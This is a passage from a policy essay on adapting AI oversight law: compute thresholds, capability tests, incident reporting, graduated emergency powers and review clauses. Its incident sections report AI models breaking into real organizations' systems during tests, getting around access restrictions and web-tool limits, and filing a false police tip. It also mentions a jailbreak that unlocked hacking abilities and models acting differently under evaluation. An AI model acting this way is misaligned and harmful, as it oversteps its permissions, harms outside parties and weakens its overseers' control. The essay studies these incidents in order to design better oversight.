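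Four months before DeepSeek released R1, California's governor warned in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that smaller, specialized models might be at least as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. He thought rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

A compute threshold goes out of date because developers learn to do more with less. Suppose a worrying ability takes 10^26 operations to train today, and the law sets its line there. Better methods and data then reduce the compute needed for the same ability by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years the ability needs

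*C*(*t*) = 10^26 / *g*^*t*

At *g* = 3, it needs about 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years, one-ninth of the threshold. The requirement falls to one-tenth of the threshold after 1/log₁₀(*g*) years.

Three is near the low end of current estimates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (early 2026) gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives about 6, with a range from 1 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Barnett works, published a much higher figure of about 60 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

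| Source of estimate | *g* | Operations needed after two years | Time to fall tenfold below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 year |
| MIRI | 60 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

MIRI's method comes closest to the legal question. For each level of ability, it tracks the least compute any model has so far needed to reach it. But each trend line is based on few models, and Epoch AI notes that fits of this kind have occasionally produced absurd figures such as 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI's own estimate is partly a judgment call, and its author admits it might change from day to day.

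The formula also treats *g* as constant, but it probably varies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that the largest gains depend on how much compute a developer uses. According to Epoch AI's summary of the experiments, switching from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which today's language models use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in small runs and 26 in runs thirty times larger. Someone training a small model may therefore gain less than the headline rate suggests.

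Epoch AI attributes much of the remaining progress to better data, including text that stronger models produce. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities and took about 3 percent of the compute. Where small models depend on large ones, a dangerous ability should usually appear above the line first. A body that watches the largest developers would then get some warning, though not much control, before smaller models gain the same ability.

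A cut-off in dollars goes out of date even faster than one in operations, because chips also get cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. If cloud prices fall at the same rate, the cost of a fixed ability falls by a factor of about 1.49*g* a year. At *g* = 10, that factor is about 15, so a gap as large as DeepSeek's could open in little more than a year.

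The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year. After two years at that rate, a new frontier model would use 25 times as much compute as one that was exactly at the threshold when the law passed. No system in use exceeded the threshold of 10^26 operations when the AI Now Institute examined it in 2024. By July 2026, Thomas counted a handful on the market that did, and if the trend holds, many unremarkable models will eventually exceed it too.

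A law aimed at the most capable models of the day therefore has to raise its threshold over time, while a law aimed at a particular dangerous ability has to lower it, so one number cannot serve both purposes. A statute that only tells an agency to keep the threshold up to date leaves out the most important choice, which is the purpose the threshold should serve, and gives companies grounds to challenge the agency whichever way it moves the number.

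### Comparing the remedies

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can amend that figure, and add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act, which it adopts alone under powers the legislature has given it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object and can extend the period by three more. At *g* = 10, the compute needed for a fixed ability would fall by more than 40 percent in three months, so even with this short procedure the Commission has to set the figure somewhat ahead of the technology.

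The Commission cannot amend the Act's basic concepts. It can adjust which models count as posing systemic risk by updating numbers that legislators expected to change. But legislators did not think to question the assumption that duties should attach to models, and only new legislation can move those duties to companies and so end the confusion over modified models.

An adjustable threshold also needs a durable legal basis. The 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, which the Commerce Department could adjust, according to Inside Global Tech. President Trump revoked the order, and the reporting rule based on it lapsed before it took effect.

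A law could instead define its scope by what models can do. Thomas would start with a threshold of 10^26 operations and have the supervising agency replace it with a capability test as testing improves. A capability test targets the danger directly, but developers can run it only on a model that already exists. Duties that apply before or during training, such as protecting the weights from theft, would therefore need a different trigger. Any weakness in the tests would also weaken the law, and some models behave differently when they detect an evaluation.

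The method that Ho and colleagues developed suggests one way to write a capability test that updates itself. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by assuming that

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. This puts every model on one scale, even if no two of them took the same tests. In late 2025 the ten best models lay within about 0.2 units of each other. A law covering every model within 0.2 units of the leader would have covered about ten, and the line would have risen with the frontier.

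But the frontier was rising by about 0.55 units a year, so a model that led the field would have fallen outside the law's scope in under five months, even though its dangerous abilities had not changed. A single scale can also miss models that are unusually strong in one area. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one based on images. A relative test is a reasonable way to find the leading models, but a law about dangerous abilities needs fixed tests for each ability.

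A law that covers companies avoids several of these problems. It can apply to all of a developer's models, including unreleased ones, and nobody has to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Ball prefers covering companies to setting compute thresholds, and Thomas reports that Anthropic has proposed defining frontier developers by a combination of financial measures. This approach works well for the leading companies, which are few, large and slow to change. It would miss a small firm that developed a dangerous ability cheaply, and a financial cut-off can go out of date much as SB 1047's did.

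Designation lets an oversight body handle exceptions to its general rules. The Commission can declare that a model below the EU threshold poses systemic risk, after weighing criteria such as its benchmark results and number of users. Thomas proposes a similar power for use against companies plainly structured to evade the rules. Designation can be fast, but the body has to know that the model exists, and officials can abuse the power to punish or spare particular firms. A duty to publish reasons and a right of appeal would reduce that danger but slow the process somewhat.

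The last remedy is to write broad duties and leave the details to guidance. SB 1047 partly took this approach by requiring developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risks of critical harm and to review their safety protocols every year. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese calls for management-based regulation, in which companies must take measures against risk but choose the measures themselves. Such duties can survive a change in training methods because they do not mention any particular method. But they demand a lot of the overseer, who has to judge whether each company's choices are good enough. The podcast *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) discusses the risk that Europe will regulate without the expertise to enforce its rules, and this risk is especially high with broad duties.

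These remedies work best together. Company-level coverage suits standing duties such as reporting and giving inspectors access. Training compute is a poor measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it before training starts, so a compute threshold remains useful for requiring advance notice. Regulators can then use capability tests to decide which models face the most burdensome restrictions, and designation to cover what the other measures miss. The EU comes closest to this combination, though its duties still apply to models rather than companies. SB 1047 also used two measures, but a model had to meet both, so the more outdated one limited which models the bill covered.

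### What the FDA's history adds

The FDA's powers over drugs grew in two large steps, both after disasters. In 1937 a company sold a liquid antibiotic dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died. No law required the company to test the product for safety. The FDA could seize it only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 then required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the agency did not object within a set period, normally sixty days, the company could go ahead.

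Frances Kelsey used that power against thalidomide by repeatedly finding the manufacturer's application incomplete. The scandal over the drug led Congress to strengthen the law again in 1962. Companies then had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and wait for the FDA's explicit approval.

Disasters persuaded Congress to pass these laws, but supporters had started work on them earlier. A bill to replace the old drug law had been before Congress since 1933, and Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959. This supports Winter and Bullock's advice to prepare before the need is obvious. The 1938 law also shows that a modest early power can be valuable, since the FDA's right to object to a new drug within sixty days was enough to keep thalidomide off the American market.

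The comparison with AI fails in two ways. First, Congress could wait for a disaster partly because the authorities can recall a drug, but they cannot recall a model once it has been copied. Second, the FDA's authority begins when a company wants to market a drug. The AI Now Institute points out that AI has no such clear boundary, because many companies build systems only for their own use, and a law that covered all of them would treat Walmart as an AI company. A law that covered only sales would miss unreleased models, so Thomas would require frontier developers to pass safety evaluations even for models they use only internally.

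The FDA's predetermined change control plans address a different problem, which is how to approve a product that will keep changing. Congress gave them a statutory basis in December 2022. The manufacturer must describe the updates it expects to make to a device, explain how it will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but any change outside the plan goes back to the agency.

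This works because a device has a stated medical purpose. The maker of software that looks for tumors in scans can promise to retrain it on images from new scanners and say in advance how many tumors the new version must find. A frontier developer cannot list the abilities its next training run will produce, and the overseer most needs to hear about the unexpected ones.

A narrower version could still be useful for AI. An oversight body could approve routine changes in advance, such as faster operation, support for another language or stricter filters, provided the developer repeats a fixed set of danger tests after each one. The advance approval would end if the test results changed or the developer carried out a large new training run. Staff could then spend their time on changes nobody could describe beforehand.

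### Legal limits on flexible mandates in the United States

American courts have made flexible mandates harder to write. For forty years, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means.

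Suppose a law covers "frontier models" without defining the term, and an agency later decides that a thousand small models working together count as one. Before 2024, a court would have accepted the agency's reading if it was reasonable. Now a court that preferred another reading would overrule the agency, perhaps after years of litigation. Broad duties with the details left to guidance are the most vulnerable, because they depend so heavily on how courts read general words.

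Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also has to show clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast "economic and political significance". In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a plan that would have cut power plants' emissions by shifting electricity generation away from coal. An agency that relied on a general power over unsafe products to start licensing all frontier training would probably face the same objection.

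Congress can avoid both problems by delegating expressly. Even *Loper Bright* allows a statute to give an agency the power to define a particular term or to "fill up the details" of a scheme. The AI Now Institute recommends that the statute founding an AI agency expressly empower the agency to interpret any ambiguity and resolve any major question the law raises.

A clause that broad may violate the nondelegation doctrine, which forbids Congress to give its legislative power to someone else. Courts usually ask whether Congress has given the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The test is lenient, and in 2025 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the fund that subsidizes American telephone and internet service. But a clause telling an agency to settle every major question about AI would invite a challenge, and a narrower delegation would be safer.

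A self-regulatory organization faces a stricter version of the rule because it is a private body. According to Thomas, its rules cannot take effect without government approval, and some courts have indicated that the supervising agency must also be able to edit them. The organization could quickly draft a new definition of "frontier developer", but the agency would still have to adopt it. Thomas would give the agency control of the threshold anyway, since incumbents would otherwise help decide which competitors the rules bind.

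A well-drafted federal clause might direct the agency to lower the compute threshold by rule whenever it finds that models below the line can give substantial help with a mass-casualty weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure. It would list the evidence the agency must consider and perhaps set a minimum for the threshold. The minimum would help in court and reassure small companies, but it would also go out of date. If the minimum were 10^24 operations and *g* = 10, an ability that first required 10^26 operations would require only 10^24 two years later. The clause should therefore let the agency designate individual models below the minimum, on published findings and subject to appeal, so that it can still act while Congress considers a new minimum.

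## Detecting capability jumps and acting on them in time

An agency's power to designate individual models is of little use if it hears about a model too late. Four steps lie between a new ability and an official response. A signal reaches the oversight body, its staff verify the signal, someone with authority decides what to do, and the developer carries out the decision. The response comes in time if

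*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄ < *W*

where *t*₁ to *t*₄ are the lengths of the four steps and *W* is the time from when the ability first exists until it causes serious harm or spreads too widely to recall. Nobody knows *W* in advance. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, *W* ends on publication day at the latest, and an agency that spends three weeks arguing over who may sign an order has three weeks less for testing.

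### Seeing models before their release

The body can best detect a capability jump by testing the model itself, which requires access. Testers now have to negotiate access for each release, and even the thirty days in Hassabis's proposal might not have revealed the cryptographic weaknesses found with unreleased models. Nguyen and colleagues propose a single agreement that combines multiyear funding with access, including to internal systems, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. A statutory right of access would be stronger, since a company can decline to renew an agreement.

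Inspectors can miss a secret program when the inspected party decides what they see, as nuclear inspectors did in Iraq. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and during the 1980s the job of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) there was to verify the nuclear material that Iraq declared. Its inspectors did this regularly and correctly, and the quantities matched. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights in Iraq. Helped by information from a defector, they uncovered a secret program to enrich uranium and design a weapon. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, a complex that inspectors had been visiting for years.

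In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing inspection agreements. It requires them to describe their whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, centrifuge manufacture and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and take swabs for dust that can reveal uranium enrichment nearby. The reform took six years. It binds only states that agree to it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

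An AI oversight body with similar rights would receive a list of every large training run and every model in internal use. It could check the list against records of chip purchases, electricity use and computer logs, and visit at short notice when the records did not match the list.

The comparison fails because AI has no equivalent of measurable nuclear material. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and it schedules inspections according to how quickly a state could turn each kind of material into a weapon. Computing power is the closest substitute, but the amount needed for a given ability keeps falling. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory wouldn't reveal the theft as it would with plutonium. Inspectors also couldn't detect a hidden model by swabbing surfaces, as they can with nuclear material. They would have to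 rely mostly on the company's records and employees.

### Incidents and near misses

The failures Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show how long such signals can take to arrive, even when a company is looking for them. On July 30 it reported that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found three such cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model does in a test.

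That search missed some transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material to share with METR, the outside evaluator. The missing transcripts included a fourth break-in, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other case as serious. Because Claude was reviewing its own model's behavior, an oversight body would want to repeat part of that review with a different developer's model.

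The same effort found milder cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, sorts them into four kinds: Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effect on the outside world, notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of test runs affected. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the behavior is becoming more common.

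On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form. It was taking a test in which it made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and then performed them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found it labeled as spam in the website's records; it had never reached them. At METR's latest doubling time, the time horizon of the best models would have grown by about two-thirds during the delay.

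A reporting deadline would have shortened only the part of those 81 days that came after Anthropic noticed the tip. California's transparency law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours and takes effect in January 2027. Both deadlines start when the company learns of the problem, so they will rarely apply to a company that doesn't check its records often. California's definition also mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their own developer, so a false tip in a spam folder would almost certainly fall outside it.

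A better rule would also require developers to check for problems. Suppose a law had required Anthropic to review the records of any internet-connected test within seven days and to tell the affected party within 72 hours of finding a problem. If the review had caught the tip, the police would have known by July 28, ten weeks earlier. Earlier discovery would have changed little for the murder investigation, but it would have mattered more for Anthropic's other tests, where the behavior could have recurred in the meantime, and for other developers running similar tests.

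Judging by the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, reporting everything immediately would overwhelm the staff. Serious incidents need to be reported within hours or days, while near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) can be reported in batches. Xavier recommends a mandatory review of both every three or six months.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), where Winter and Bullock work, considers voluntary reports insufficient. According to LawAI, Mackenzie Arnold, who directs its US policy work, wants mandatory reporting with powers to investigate and more insight into how companies use models internally. A public database cannot provide that insight. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, lists the first three break-ins Anthropic announced, dated April to July, but omits the one from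 January.

Penalties can discourage a company from searching at all, though. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts voluntarily, and fining it for each discovery would have given it a reason to search fewer. American aviation met this problem after a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake on the same approach, but there was no system for warning other airlines. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report such events confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The regulator generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A similar system for AI could protect prompt reports, but it should not protect concealment, because a developer controls far more of the evidence than a pilot does.

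### Insiders, outsiders and forecasts

Employees may know about a dangerous ability long before anyone formally reports it. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give each person who uses it monthly updates. The law's specific protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger by chance might not qualify. An internal channel also fails when the managers who receive the report are the problem. The oversight body therefore needs its own intake staff, with security clearances and the legal right to hear trade secrets despite a confidentiality agreement. Even then, a report may come within a day, or it may never come because few people work on the most sensitive projects and an employer can often guess who spoke.

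Outsiders catch other problems. Anthropic discovered the January break-in because METR had requested transcripts and someone had to assemble the files, before METR had analyzed anything. The operator of one link-shortening service contacted Anthropic about traffic from Claude. An oversight body can collect such complaints at little expense by publishing a telephone number and answering it. Forecasts are too uncertain to justify an order against a company, but staff can use them to decide which tests to build next.

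### Verifying a signal without causing harm

Staff who receive a signal that a model has gained an ability have to find out whether the ability is real, how reliably the model shows it and whether existing safeguards contain it. They need the model itself, secure computers and experts in the relevant field. METR's standard measurement takes one to two weeks. Testing an unfamiliar ability takes longer because someone has to design the test first.

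Testing a model can itself cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as it usually did then, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds for the public. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. The institute published its own account on August 4 and no longer enables internet access by default.

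Anthropic has also switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring reliably catches such behavior. This makes testing safer but less informative, because some tests used the internet to show staff how Claude handled real-world tasks. An oversight body faces the same tradeoff, and could run most tests offline and a few supervised tests on live systems whose owners have agreed.

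Verification also has to establish why a model acted as it did. Anthropic edited one of the break-in transcripts to give stronger signs that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. If it had stopped, a clearer instruction might have been enough to fix the problem. The result suggests a problem in the model that better test software alone would not solve.

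Secrecy slows this work. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would be a prime target for spies. They propose setting up three levels of disclosure before the first classified finding: public ratings, findings confidential to the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. Otherwise, they expect secrecy to expand until the public learns very little.

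The usual model for investigating incidents is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent American agency that investigates transport accidents. It keeps teams on call at all hours, so it doesn't have to recruit experts after a crash. It cannot write rules or impose fines, but it publishes findings and recommendations, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, must respond to the recommendations. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, partly because an investigator may have to conclude that the regulator was at fault. Manufacturers and airlines help gather facts but take no part in the analysis, and courts may not admit the board's conclusions about the cause in lawsuits for damages.

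An AI investigator separate from the regulator could have examined the July break-ins and the British incident, which involved a government tester. All four break-ins that Anthropic found came from exercises built by the same outside partner. An investigator could have warned any other customers of that partner without first proving that anyone broke the law.

The NTSB learns from crashes, however, and some AI harms could be too large to learn from afterwards, so its methods suit AI near misses better than AI catastrophes. Its final reports often take more than a year. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a late report is still useful, but developers may have replaced an AI model several times by then. The board's methods also depend on a duty to preserve records. Regulators require airliners to carry flight recorders, but an AI developer may delete its logs unless a law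 forbids it.

### June 2026: acting without a prepared procedure

In June 2026, the American government showed that it could act within hours of a decision, but it had much more trouble explaining what it was doing. President Trump's June 2 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models and disclaimed any mandatory license. The legal forum Just Security pointed out that the order also cited no statute that could have supported such a license.

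On June 12, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department acted under export control laws, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it had to disable both models for everyone. Its older models stayed online.

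Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics, but officials had told it about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos whose safeguards blocked its strongest hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique unlocked those abilities in only one narrow case and that people could get similar results from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which remained available. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute.

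Next, on June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations the government had vetted. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) quotes the company as saying this should not become "the long-term default". *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), argued the same day that a supposedly voluntary program had become a system of compulsory approval.

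Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, and access returned on July 1. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the change to safeguards the company had added. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited the department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the original restrictions and that the law did not require them to.

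Supporters of the order can point out that it worked quickly, while the models were still on Anthropic's servers and could be recalled. Anthropic had earlier called Mythos too dangerous for broad release. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus told followers that a company that markets its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. But others suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Outsiders could not rule that out, because no standard or findings had been published.

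The order was also poorly suited to the danger. Officials used the power they had, which was over exports, but a jailbreak works for Americans as well as foreigners. The directive stopped Americans from using it only because Anthropic felt unable to cut off foreign users alone. If Anthropic could have checked every user's nationality, an American criminal would have kept access to Fable 5 and the jailbreak. By Anthropic's account, anyone could also have turned to GPT-5.5.

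The next episode is not yet much more predictable. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). In mid-October, Conner (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered or whether companies under it could share models with foreign governments. That uncertainty could hamper joint work with the British institute.

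### Triggers and graduated powers

A trigger is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that starts a specified action when met. Xavier proposes "if-then" triggers that would automatically bring in stricter access controls, independent review or suspension when certain abilities or patterns of incidents appear. No one has tested the idea empirically yet. Its main attraction is that people can argue about the standard before a particular company's money is at stake.

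If officials had only one drastic power and one trigger for using it, they would tend to do nothing or do too much. Graduated powers let them respond to weak evidence with a mild measure. One possible version has four levels, with time limits that a legislature would have to adjust.

| Power | Example of a trigger | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More testing | One worrying test result or a credible report from an employee | Senior technical staff | 14 days |
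| Required correction | A second team reproduces a failure of the safeguards | Head of the body | Until the fix passes a retest |
| Delay of release | A second team confirms a dangerous ability and no safeguard contains it | Head of the body, with written findings | 30 days, renewable |
| Emergency halt | Serious harm is under way or appears imminent | Head of the body and one outside official | 7 days, unless a court extends it |

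Under these rules, the jailbreak of June 2026 would first have led to more testing, including on GPT-5.5. If a second team had reproduced it, the body could have ordered Anthropic to repair the safeguard for all users. A halt would have required evidence of ongoing or imminent serious harm.

One argument for graduated powers is that some measures cost far more than others. If a measure would fully prevent a harm of size *L* and costs *C*, it is worth taking when the probability of the harm exceeds *C*/*L*. For a possible $10 billion loss, a $1 million retest is justified when the probability exceeds 1 in 10,000, while a $500 million halt is justified only when it exceeds 5 percent. But if *L* is human extinction, the formula would justify a halt on almost any suspicion, so the law should require some minimum evidence however large the feared harm.

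Automatic triggers are best used to order more tests. They prevent officials from ignoring an unwelcome result, and an unnecessary test does little damage. A person should decide on delays and halts, because the measurements are noisy and a developer can tune a model to score just below a known threshold. The statute should also specify which ordinary procedures, such as public notice and comment, an emergency order may postpone. Otherwise a court may have to settle that question during the emergency.

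### False alarms, missed alarms and lifting a restriction

Dangerous abilities are rare, so even a good test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a body tests 200 models, two of which have a dangerous ability. A test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones will flag about 12 models, of which about 15 percent are dangerous. If staff then run a second, independent test of the same quality on the flagged models, about 77 percent of those it also flags will be dangerous.

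Requiring a model to fail both tests before it is flagged as dangerous raises the share of dangerous models that go undetected from 10 to 19 percent. The tests may also not be independent, because a model that recognizes one evaluation may recognize the other. An oversight body should therefore keep watching a model that failed only one test.

Companies complain about false alarms, which makes them easy to count, but an incident that a review misses stays hidden until something goes wrong or someone looks again, as Anthropic did in August. An oversight body can estimate its miss rate by planting staged incidents among the records its staff and software review, then counting how many they find. It should test the searches that developers run in the same way.

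The people who decide whether to lift a restriction should not be the ones who imposed it. An official who orders a halt and later lifts it will be blamed if the model causes harm and get little credit if it does not, so keeping the halt is safer for the official's career. A political appointee may have the opposite incentive and trade a restriction away for something unrelated. In June 2026 the same Cabinet department imposed the controls, judged the improvements and lifted the controls. A separate panel, using a new test run by staff who had no part in the first decision, would be harder to accuse of acting on either incentive. It should publish its reasons, with the dangerous details removed.

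What happens by default when a halt reaches its deadline matters as much as the panel that reviews it. A halt on a model that runs on the company's own servers should end automatically unless someone renews it with new findings, because officials can order the company to switch the model off again within hours. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so a restriction on publication should continue past its deadline until the panel has ruled. The panel should have its own deadline so that it cannot block a release simply by failing to meet.

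## Review clauses and sunset clauses

A restriction on one model and the law behind it both need a rule for what happens when their deadlines pass. A review clause legally requires a rule or body to be re-examined at set times or after set events, but the rule continues unless somebody changes it. A sunset clause ends a rule, power or body on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Both can lead to the same hearings and reports, but if the legislature does nothing, only the sunset clause ends the rule.

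Congress often does nothing, because the House, the Senate and the president can each usually stop a bill. Suppose a law makes developers report dangerous abilities. If the law has a review clause, a developer that dislikes the duty has to assemble a majority to repeal it. With a sunset clause, the duty expires unless Congress renews it, so the developer only has to delay the renewal. But if the temporary provision is something the industry wants, such as a ban on state AI laws, the industry has to win the vote to renew it.

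### Reviews that nobody carried out

Four American presidents, from Jimmy Carter to Bill Clinton, ordered agencies to re-examine their old rules. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, found that only one of these efforts, a 90-day review under George H. W. Bush in 1992, had left a public account of its results.

They were looking for planned adaptation, which means committing in advance to re-examine a policy and systematically gathering new evidence for that review. They used an earlier report and conversations with lawyers and officials to list 32 federal initiatives that were supposed to revise existing rules. Nineteen belonged to environmental, health or safety agencies, four belonged to defense, trade or banking agencies, and nine covered the whole government.

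More than half of the initiatives failed the first check, which was whether they had happened and had dealt with the substance of the rules. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that anyone had kept them. They also could not confirm that the Federal Aviation Administration had carried out its plan to ask the public regularly for its "worst three" rules.

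A few other agencies altered or dropped rules without making a concerted effort to find out what the rules had achieved. Several more learned how their rules had worked but did not change them. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used the studies to adjust a rule.

The five remaining initiatives covered air-quality standards, aviation safety (through the National Transportation Safety Board's accident investigations), the monitoring of drugs after approval, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. In all five, the people who assessed the evidence worked separately from those who decided on the rule.

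Outsiders had imposed these duties on the agencies. Congress wrote the reviews into the air-quality law and made the safety board independent, and the push for stronger drug monitoring came from outside the FDA after headlines about the painkiller Vioxx. Agencies had understandable reasons to resist. Some officials said their budgets barely covered new rules. Reversing a rule can also look like weakness, and a rule that might soon be gone is hard to enforce. Companies and campaigners rarely asked for reviews either. McCray and colleagues suggest that companies prefer a poor rule to a changing one, and that campaigners expect to do worse than companies in repeated disputes over the same rule.

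The search was informal, so it may have missed good programs, and reviews that could not be confirmed may still have taken place. The five programs are also not evidence that planned adaptation produces better rules, because they were not compared with similar programs that lacked it. The finding about broken promises is more useful for AI. A promise to review rules will probably not be kept if no outsider can enforce the date and nobody pays for the evidence.

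### The air-quality reviews

McCray and colleagues regard the air-quality program as the most developed of the five. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for six common pollutants. In 1977, Congress required a scientific review of each limit every five years, beginning in 1980. The requirement was a last-minute detail, added while the House and Senate reconciled their bills. In each review, EPA researchers summarize the science on a pollutant's health effects, and a committee of outside scientists checks the summary. Policy officials consider whether to recommend a new limit only after that check.

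The EPA repeatedly missed the five-year deadline and began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to proceed. The Act lets private citizens sue the agency for neglecting a duty with a fixed date. The American Lung Association did so over an overdue review of the limit on airborne particles. A federal court set a schedule in 1994, and the EPA finished the review in 1997, ten years after the previous revision.

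These late reviews still changed both what the rule measured and how much it allowed. The original limit covered total suspended particulates, a measure of soot and dust that included fairly large grains. Later studies linked health harms more closely to small particles, which travel deeper into the lungs. In 1987 the EPA switched to PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometers across), and in 1997 it added a limit for PM2.5 (particles up to 2.5 micrometers across). Reviewers of a compute threshold should be just as willing to ask whether computing power is still the right thing to measure.

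Congress also gave the EPA considerably more money for research on particles than the agency had requested, and the National Academies guided a ten-year program of studies on the questions the EPA would have to answer in its coming reviews. McCray and colleagues argue that scheduled reviews create demand for such research, since few people will fund work on a question that the government treats as closed.

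The comparison with AI fails because AI changes quickly. Soot affected the lungs in the same way in 1987 and 1997, so a review that comes five years late can still use old studies. A late review of AI rules may have to start again because it covers models that did not exist when the evidence was gathered.

### What happened when the end date arrived

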